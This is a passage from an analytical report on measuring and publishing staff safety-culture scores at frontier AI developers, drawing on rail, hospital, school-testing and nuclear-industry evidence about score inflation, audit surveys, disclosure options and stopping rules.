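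A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her managers are responsive and act on 80% of clear complaints, and a 50% chance that they are unresponsive and act on only 20%. Before the survey, she gives a complaint a 50% chance of leading to action. If the survey reveals a serious problem and nothing happens, she should lower the chance that her managers are responsive to 20%, and the chance that they will act on her next complaint to 32%. If reporting a fault is worth the trouble to her only when that chance is at least 40%, she will no longer report faults.

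Responsive managers ignore one complaint in five in this example, so the survey could lead her to stop reporting to managers who would have acted on most of her complaints. Even if she is right that her managers are unresponsive, they would have acted on some of them.

If her managers visibly deal with the problem that the survey revealed, she should instead raise her estimate for the next complaint from 50% to 68%. Whether a survey is a risk or an opportunity for a company therefore depends on whether it has already decided to act on the results.

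There is little evidence for this route. Some factory workers in Pransky's study gave managers' earlier inaction as a reason for not reporting injuries, but they were describing individual reports, not surveys. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives in vain about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, but they too raised the problem directly rather than through a survey.

### The Norwegian rail administration

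The assessments of Norway's national rail administration show that an organisation can respond to a culture assessment with a great deal of activity, score much higher the next time, and still repeat its old mistakes. In 2009 the safety regulator renewed the administration's authorisation for three years on condition that it improved its safety management, including its culture. The administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess that culture in 2010 and again in 2011. Rolfsen, an organisational psychologist at DNV, described both rounds.

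DNV sent anonymous questionnaires to managers and other employees, with response rates of 74% in 2010 and nearly 80% in 2011. Its consultants also held more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each across the two rounds. They spoke to the unions and to people at every level and in different regions.

According to the questionnaires, staff thought their organisation was good at reporting problems. In the interviews, they said they reported technical faults and incidents caused by outside companies, but not their own or their colleagues' mistakes. They considered it disloyal to report a colleague and feared punishment for themselves. The missing reports limited what the organisation could learn and helped convince people that the railway was perfectly safe.

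Managers also gave much higher scores to questions that contained the word "safety" than to questions on related subjects that didn't. When the consultants asked why, a typical answer was that the word made "our organisational reflexes kick in". One interviewee, when asked what would cause the next big rail accident, said it must be something in nature. As DNV was finishing its first interviews, a simple misunderstanding sent empty container wagons rolling out of control from a shunting yard in Oslo into the harbour, killing three people.

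After DNV's first report, the administration held one-day safety workshops for all employees and pushed hard for more incident reports. The 2011 questionnaire scores were significantly higher on nearly every topic, and the number of reports had risen dramatically. Rolfsen nevertheless concluded that the culture hadn't changed, for these reasons:

- Apart from some managers, most interviewees struggled to name any change in daily work that would explain the better scores.
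- They still said the same things about which incidents they did and didn't report. The number of reports had grown mainly because the administration had combined several sources in one database.
- Scores rose about equally on every topic, although the administration had worked hardest on learning from incidents. This suggested that staff were reacting to management's greater attention to safety in general.

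In 2010, the consultants had found a widespread belief that rules and barriers made the railway safe. Many of the measures meant to correct the culture were based on the same belief, and on the assumption that accidents happen because front-line workers are careless about the rules. But workers had explained in the interviews that there were too many rules for anyone to know, and that they couldn't follow them all and still get the job done. Telling them to comply more strictly would not solve that. Rolfsen thought managers should first have asked why people broke the rules, and then written procedures with those who had to use them.

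There were signs of improvement too. After a controller came close to sending two trains towards each other on a single track, managers looked at the scattered procedures and the design of the control room. Several employees said that in the past the controller's boss would simply have blamed him.

Rolfsen's conclusion is plausible but not certain. DNV had assumed before the second round that the interval was too short for cultural change, and there was no comparison group. A consultancy that sells interviews also has an interest in finding that questionnaires aren't enough. The account doesn't show that the assessments made the railway's culture worse. The danger was that managers who had only the 2011 questionnaires would have thought the problem was solved, and a regulator might have agreed.

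### When measurement helps

The best evidence that publishing scores can do good comes from hospitals in Wisconsin. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) tested whether hospitals do more to improve when the public can see their results, in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 24 hospitals appeared in a public report, while 98 others received either a private report on their own performance or no report. The researchers then asked the hospitals how many improvement activities they had under way in heart and maternity care.

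Nine months after publication, the hospitals in the public report were doing more to improve than those that had received a private one, especially in areas where they had scored badly. Publishing low scores prompted managers to work on the problems more than private feedback did.

Hibbard and Stockard did not randomly assign hospitals to publicity, though they called their design experimental. The 24 hospitals that faced publicity were part of an existing reporting system and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Counting improvement activities is also a weak measure, because some of them could be of little use. *Hospital Performance Reports*, the follow-up study by Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), partly answers that objection, because it found better results in the clinical area that the report covered. Its consumer surveys also suggested that the report had affected hospitals'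 reputations.

Neither finding rules out that hospitals took the effort from other work. In a separate Wisconsin initiative, public reporting led groups of doctors to improve in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. But the Commonwealth Fund reported that the groups could act on only some of the measures. If they had to choose even among the published measures, work that those measures didn't cover may well have lost out.

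Private feedback can also change how managers behave. In a study published in 2014, the psychologists Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek asked workers about their most recent conversation with their supervisor, particularly whether it had covered safety as well as production. Some supervisors, chosen at random, had two individual feedback sessions based on the answers of seven to nine of their workers, while the others had none. Safety climate, teamwork and the results of independent safety audits improved in the group that received feedback but not in the other.

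The audits show that more than the workers' opinions had changed. The feedback was specific and private, and it concerned something each supervisor could do differently the next day. A published grade for a whole AI company has none of these advantages. The study is therefore good evidence for surveying staff and discussing the answers with their managers, but it gives little support to publishing a ranking of companies.

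### Whether culture is something to deploy

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as an instrument that a company can deploy. They take this idea from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. On their account, culture consists of norms and meanings that developed over an organisation's history and reflect who has power in it. Culture influences which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but this makes the flight safer only if the airline has already decided to accept the cost of the delay.

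If this is right, a company can't add a speak-up campaign and expect a predictable gain in safety, and it can't fix its culture by appointing an official critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the role as a formality. A target such as "raise the culture score by ten points" encourages managers to look for fixes like these that they can put in place before the next survey.

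Kroll and colleagues' objection applies to a measurement if someone treats it as proof of safety or if nothing happens when the result is bad, but not to measurement in general. They note that other high-risk industries have clear metrics for judging their safety controls, and ask how AI could develop a similar empirical basis.

Kroll and colleagues praise one kind of target, the "error budget", which large internet companies use to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes early, engineers can insist on delaying new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but have to justify it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders have committed themselves before anyone is under pressure to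 launch.

An AI developer could make a similar commitment about safety concerns, such as postponing launches while more than five serious ones remain open. But a computer can record how long a website was down, whereas people decide whether to raise a concern and whether to call it serious. A manager who wanted to launch would have a strong reason to keep the number from going above five. The error budget is therefore a poor model for targets based on what employees choose to say, though it is a good one for targets based on events that nobody can easily hide.

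Kroll and colleagues support their view mainly with disasters such as the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl. These cases show that a culture can make good rules ineffective, but since they are all failures, they can't show how often companies have deliberately improved their cultures. The Israeli-led supervisor study suggests that a fairly simple intervention can change at least one part of a culture, the way supervisors talk to their teams, within months.

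### Before-and-after evidence from AI companies

Nobody has published before-and-after evidence on whether measurement improved or damaged the safety culture of a frontier AI developer. Without a published staff survey, researchers have no baseline. The AI Safety Index cannot replace such a survey, partly because its indicators have changed between editions.

The closest examples concern what companies publish. Developers disclosed more about their models after the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, and OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy after AIWI reviewed it. Both suggest that outside assessment can get a company to change a document, but it is unknown whether employees then felt safer.

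Tomek Korbak claimed that colleagues at OpenAI became afraid to raise concerns, but he attributed the change to dismissals, and no survey or score was involved. Kroll and colleagues cite interviews and other studies in which people who work on responsible AI said that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered their work. These findings are a reason to measure the problem, but they can't show what effect measuring it would have.

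The first developer to publish a staff survey could provide better evidence if it had also surveyed its staff before announcing that it would publish, because any answers given after the announcement might already be affected by the plan to publish.

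## Detecting distorted scores and deciding who should see them

A survey taken before anyone announces that scores will be published also makes it easier to detect inflation later. Education researchers detect it by comparing gains on a test that matters to schools with gains on one that doesn't. Daniel Koretz did much to develop this method, and his best-known results come from Kentucky.

### Koretz's comparison of two tests

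In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS and rewarded or penalised schools according to their results, which rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Sheila Barron, 1998) examined how much of the rise reflected real learning. It compared KIRIS results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no direct consequences for their schools.

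Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while the state's NAEP reading scores hardly changed. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but roughly four times as much on KIRIS. Consistent with this, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

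Texas had a similar gap. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found that between 1994 and 1998 fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. They argued that if pupils tried less hard on NAEP because it didn't count, this should lower scores by a similar amount each year and so leave the gains unaffected.

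*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, questions whether high stakes alone cause score inflation. If they did, inflation should be worse in school years closer to a high-stakes exam and in states where more depends on the results. The same check is worth making on AI companies. If high stakes cause inflation, culture scores that investors use should be more inflated than scores nobody reads.

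Kentucky and Texas are also unusual. Koretz said in Education Week (2008) that Kentucky provided some of the most serious examples of inflation in the research literature. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that from 2009 to 2024, state scores across the country rose faster than NAEP scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Some of that gap may exist because the tests cover different things. On a culture survey with a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap like the one in Kentucky reading would be about 15 points, while a gap growing at the recent national average rate would widen by about one point every two years.

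A small gap can still matter if the real gains are also small. Education Week (2011) reported a National Academies finding that school accountability had raised achievement by only about 0.08 standard deviations on average, as measured by outside tests such as NAEP.

### An audit survey for culture scores

An audit survey is a confidential, low-stakes survey run alongside a high-stakes one to check it. Suppose a developer's published culture score rises from 70 to 82 in a year, while its audit score rises from 70 to 71. The estimated inflation is the difference between the two gains, or 11 points.

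Chance could explain some of that but is unlikely to explain all of it. If 300 independent respondents answer each survey and their scores have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of 20/√300, or about 1.15 points. The estimate combines four averages, which doubles the standard error to about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points, well above zero.

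Smaller inflation is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting inflation of 3 points, the publisher would need about 1,400 respondents per survey, which a small developer may not have. With only 50 respondents per survey, estimates of up to about 11 points could be due to chance.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

1. The audit survey stays low-stakes, even after staff learn what it is for.
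2. Both surveys cover the same parts of the culture.
3. The same kinds of people answer both surveys in both years.
4. Staff answer both at about the same time, and answering one does not affect the other.
5. The published score was not already inflated in the first year. If it was, the method finds only the increase in inflation.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Employees who want to protect their company have a reason to give the same flattering answers in both surveys if they know that somebody will compare them. If they inflate the audit score by 6 points, to 77, the estimated inflation falls from 11 points to 5. Employees who want to embarrass their managers could give overly negative answers in the audit survey, which would make honest published scores look inflated.

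Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP low-stakes but not no-stakes, because states and large districts still care how they do. An audit survey would have much higher stakes if a regulator fined companies for a large gap between their audit and published scores. It is safer to use the gap only to decide how much to trust the published scores. The publisher should tell staff what the audit survey is for, because hiding its purpose would work only until the first results came out and would give staff good reason to distrust the next survey.

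Varying the questions also makes scores harder to inflate. Koretz pointed out that schools can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test. NAEP gives each pupil a sample of its questions. A publisher could similarly write 60 questions and give each employee a random 15. With 300 respondents, each question would get about 75 answers. Managers would find it harder to coach teams on 60 questions than on ten, and the audit survey could cover more of the culture.

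Real improvement can also produce a gap if it occurs mainly in areas the published survey covers, so Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, considered the simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large. A more sensitive method is to examine which parts of performance improved. Suppose the share of staff who say they can raise concerns goes up by 15 points, but the share who raised one and received a useful answer goes up by only 1. Coaching would explain this pattern, but so would a new policy that nobody had needed yet.

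A change in who takes part can make the check itself harder to interpret. Kentucky's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but the share of pupils left out of the average, weighted to represent the state, grew from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis by Wise, who reviewed the results for the federal government. Leaving out more pupils with disabilities could have raised the average. Education Week (1999) reported that Wise concluded the rise was "clearly significant" even in the worst case. An AI company could create the same doubt by reclassifying some staff as contractors between two surveys.

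Audit surveys can also be too imprecise to rely on alone. reardon and colleagues estimated the reliability of a state's two-year NAEP trend at 0.45, so more than half of the variation in measured trends is error. They found that a state's own test, after a statistical correction, could sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than the measured NAEP trend did. But the correction relied on data from hundreds of trends, and a publisher scoring nine AI companies would have little idea how large the usual gap between the two measures was.

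### Interviews, departures, silence and costly conduct

Outside interviewers can check a survey by asking about particular events. An engineer can easily tick "agree" beside a statement that managers welcome objections, but she will find it harder to invent an account of the last time she objected to a launch and what her manager did. Frightened people may still decline to be interviewed or tell a safe story, and each interview takes so long that the sample is usually small. The company should not choose who takes part, which OpenAI does for its outside assessors. An interviewer who knows the company's score may hear what she expects, so the publisher should not tell her the score.

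People who have resigned no longer fear losing their job, though they may still need a reference or own shares in the company. An outside organisation could interview them six months after they leave, when fewer of them depend on their old manager. But leavers are not typical employees. If 100 of a company's 1,000 staff leave in a year and 40 of them complain about safety, the company should investigate, but the complaints are weak evidence of what the 900 who stayed think. Exit interviews can also miss a problem if the people who notice it stay and keep quiet.

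Response rates by team can reveal low participation that a company-wide rate hides. If 950 employees reply at a rate of 82% and 50 safety testers at 30%, the overall rate is still 79%. The low rate doesn't prove that the testers are afraid, because they may have had a deadline that week. A high rate doesn't prove candour either, because a manager can get everyone to reply by checking who hasn't.

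Conduct that is costly to fake may be the best check on a survey that asks whether safety comes first. A developer that delays a finished product for a month because a junior researcher found a fault loses revenue, and it would have little reason to accept that loss if it didn't care about the fault. But outsiders would need internal records to know why the launch moved. The company may have delayed because the product was not ready, or announced an early date so that it could postpone it later. A rich company can also afford more delays than a poor one, and a careful company may find its faults early enough that it never has to delay.

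These checks can fail together, because fear may keep the same people from answering the survey, speaking to an interviewer and complaining as they leave. Four reassuring results may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A disagreement between the checks is more useful, because the publisher then knows where to look.

### Five ways to disclose the results

A publisher can also reduce distortion by limiting who sees the score. Nobody has compared different forms of disclosure at AI companies, so the following judgements rest on incentives and on evidence from other fields:

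| What is disclosed | Candour | Gaming | Public accountability | Comparison between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full results, to everyone | Probably worst, because any answer can affect the company's reputation | Strongest incentive, because every user adds to the stakes | Greatest, if the score is sound | Easy, but unreliable if companies inflate by different amounts |
| Broad bands, such as low, medium and high | Better where a few points cannot change the band | Strong near the boundaries, weak elsewhere | Moderate | Rough |
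| Method and participation only | Better, because the answers stay private | Managers may press staff to reply | The public learns whether the company asked, but not what staff answered | Only of how seriously companies ask |
| Full results, to a regulator alone | Depends on whether staff trust the regulator | Strong if the regulator acts on the score | Indirect, through the regulator | Possible for the regulator |
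| Full results, inside the company alone | Good if staff trust their managers, poor if they don't | Weak, unless bonuses depend on the score | None | None |

Once a score is public, its publisher can't control how people use it. Ho and Polikoff cite research finding that parents paid more for homes when the local school was graded A rather than B. The grades were meant to hold schools accountable, but they also gave homeowners a financial stake in the results.

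Broad bands remove some of this pressure and shift the rest to companies just below a cutoff. If the top band starts at 80, a company at 78 needs only two more points to reach it, while a company at 70 could gain five and stay in the same band. Ho and Polikoff report that schools under such rules have concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark. They also note that cut scores discard information about everyone else. Readers could not tell a company at 61 from one at 79 if both were in the middle band.

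Publishing only the survey's method and participation would tell outsiders more than they know now, though it sounds evasive. A developer would have to say who ran its survey, what they asked, which staff received it and how many replied in each large group. Outsiders could then criticise a survey that left out contractors or had no questions about launches. But readers might mistake a well-designed survey for evidence of a good culture.

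Internal use gives managers the best chance to fix a problem before it becomes a scandal, as the Israeli study of supervisors suggests, but it also lets them ignore the results. Staff who fear their managers more than they fear the press may be less candid in an internal survey than in a regulator's.

### The nuclear industry's confidential ratings

The American nuclear industry has kept high-stakes ratings confidential for decades. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years to watch people work and interview them. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the rating with the company's chief executive but not the public.

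The ratings still matter a good deal, even though they are secret. At private meetings, chief executives learn how their peers were rated, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Managers therefore have much the same reason to impress the inspectors as they would if the institute published the ratings. Secrecy does protect candour in other ways, because employees and inspectors can discuss a fault without expecting it to come up in a newspaper or in court.

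In his 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees attributed much of its influence to pressure between chief executives. He also described how that pressure failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the institute privately criticised the management for years without getting it to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty.

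Critics object that people who live near a plant cannot see a rating that its insurer can use. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the commission for safety reports that the institute had shared with it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them, because the institute had provided them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public. The commission had argued that it might stop receiving such reports if it had to publish them. That concern was reasonable, but so was the critics' objection, because the public can't judge a regulator that keeps its evidence secret.

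AI companies could not simply copy this arrangement. The commission inspects nuclear plants itself and publishes its findings, so the public does not depend on the institute's ratings. No public authority yet does the same for frontier AI developers. Most power companies did not compete for the same customers, so they had less to fear from sharing information, and they had a reason to share it because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete directly, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers interview their staff.

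### Promising to react less to a score

As the discussion of inflation showed, a regulator may make smaller errors if it commits in advance to giving a score less weight than it seems to deserve. Frankel and Kartik prove that this holds in their model for any starting point where the regulator has already adjusted its weight to the inflation it sees.

How much the promise helps depends on how easily companies can inflate their scores. The table uses Frankel and Kartik's formulas for the simple case in which culture and the capacity to inflate are unrelated and there is no sampling noise. The left column gives the spread of inflation across companies, if the regulator took scores at face value, as a multiple of the spread of true culture. Errors are average squared errors, compared with 100% for a regulator that ignores the scores:

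| Spread of inflation | Error at face value | Weight and error if the regulator keeps adjusting | Weight and error if it commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.85, 15% | 0.77, 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.68, 32% | 0.59, 29% |
| 2 | 400% | 0.50, 50% | 0.42, 46% |

Most of the improvement comes from discounting the scores. Committing in advance adds only a little, though it adds more if companies with good cultures inflate their scores less. With a correlation of −0.5 between culture and the capacity to inflate, and a spread of 1, committing in advance cuts the error from 53% to 43%.

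The promise is hard to keep because the regulator can reduce its error by breaking it after companies have responded. Suppose the regulator has promised a weight of 0.59 and companies have inflated their scores accordingly. Its best weight would then be 0.74, which would cut its error from 29% to about 26%. Companies that expected this change would inflate their scores more in the first place, so the regulator needs a binding commitment, such as a published rule that a culture score can change a company's inspection hours by at most a tenth.

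Reacting less to a score also weakens any incentive it gives companies to improve. Frankel and Kartik leave that incentive out of their model, so their result is a better guide for an insurer who wants to know which company is safer than for a regulator who wants to make them all safer.

### What auditors could examine

A regulator or insurer would have less need for a published score if trusted outsiders could study the company directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover models and whole organisations, including how a company makes safety decisions. Auditors could see governance records and interview staff, with more access for audits that are broader or meant to provide more confidence.

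Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically assess slower-changing things such as safety culture in depth, while automated systems monitor fast-changing ones such as a model's behaviour. They also want reviews after major events, such as a serious incident or a new model. Reviews after major events matter for culture too. If a company dismisses several safety researchers, as OpenAI did, staff may within days become less willing to speak up, and an earlier assessment would no longer describe them. Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions under which it is valid and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

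Several of the proposed safeguards would make gaming harder. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and would protect those criteria against gaming. They would also disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

They suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. For culture, this would provide some public accountability and better protect the people interviewed. But executives who read the full report might recognise a critic from her account of a meeting, so auditors would have to remove identifying details from that version too.

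Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. A culture audit would therefore still depend partly on the company's good faith for the foreseeable future.

### A validation plan with conditions for stopping

Ho and Polikoff warn against validating a test for one use and leaving whoever later uses it for accountability to check that use. A publisher of culture scores should instead decide how people will use them, and look for harm from that use, before releasing anything. Kane's list of the claims behind a score is a good starting point. The publisher could then take these steps:

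1. Run the audit survey and the first interviews before telling companies or staff that it may publish scores.
2. State in public who should use the score, for what, and which uses it has not tested.
3. Name the harms it expects, how it will look for them, and which results will stop publication.
4. Run a trial year, in which a random half of each company's staff answer a survey whose results will be published and the other half answer one for internal use only.
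5. Give the decision to stop to people who don't earn money from the score.

The trial would directly measure how much publication changes people's answers. With 500 employees in each half and a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the halves would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The publisher must keep its promises to both halves, or the next trial will fail. The trial would not detect coaching that affected everyone equally, so it could not replace the audit survey.

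The conditions for stopping might look like this, with thresholds that are only illustrations:

| Expected harm | Where to look | Result that stops publication |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Published gains compared with audit survey gains | Estimated inflation above 5 points |
| More silence | An audit question, with the protection of randomised response in large groups, on whether staff have kept quiet about a concern | A rise of more than 8 points, once the margin of error is below 8 |
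| Retaliation | Interviews with current and former staff | One confirmed attempt by a manager to identify a critic from the survey |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | Time taken to repair a random sample of reported faults | The typical repair takes a quarter longer than before |
| Misreading | A test in which ordinary readers explain what the score means | More than a third think it rates the safety of the company's models |

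The publisher should test for misreading before the first release, because the test doesn't require any company's real score. Detecting the other harms requires data from at least a year of publication. Even then, a slower repair time may have nothing to do with the score, and with only nine companies there would be no good comparison group. The publisher should pause publication while it investigates the cause.

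Any threshold will produce some false alarms. With the standard error of 2.3 from the earlier example, a company with no inflation would exceed the 5-point limit about 1.5% of the time, and one with 11 points of inflation would almost always exceed it. Across nine companies with no inflation, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 13%. The publisher could therefore suspend a company's score after one bad result and repeat both surveys before withdrawing it permanently. If earlier scores were also affected, the publisher would need to withdraw those too, or the company could keep quoting them.
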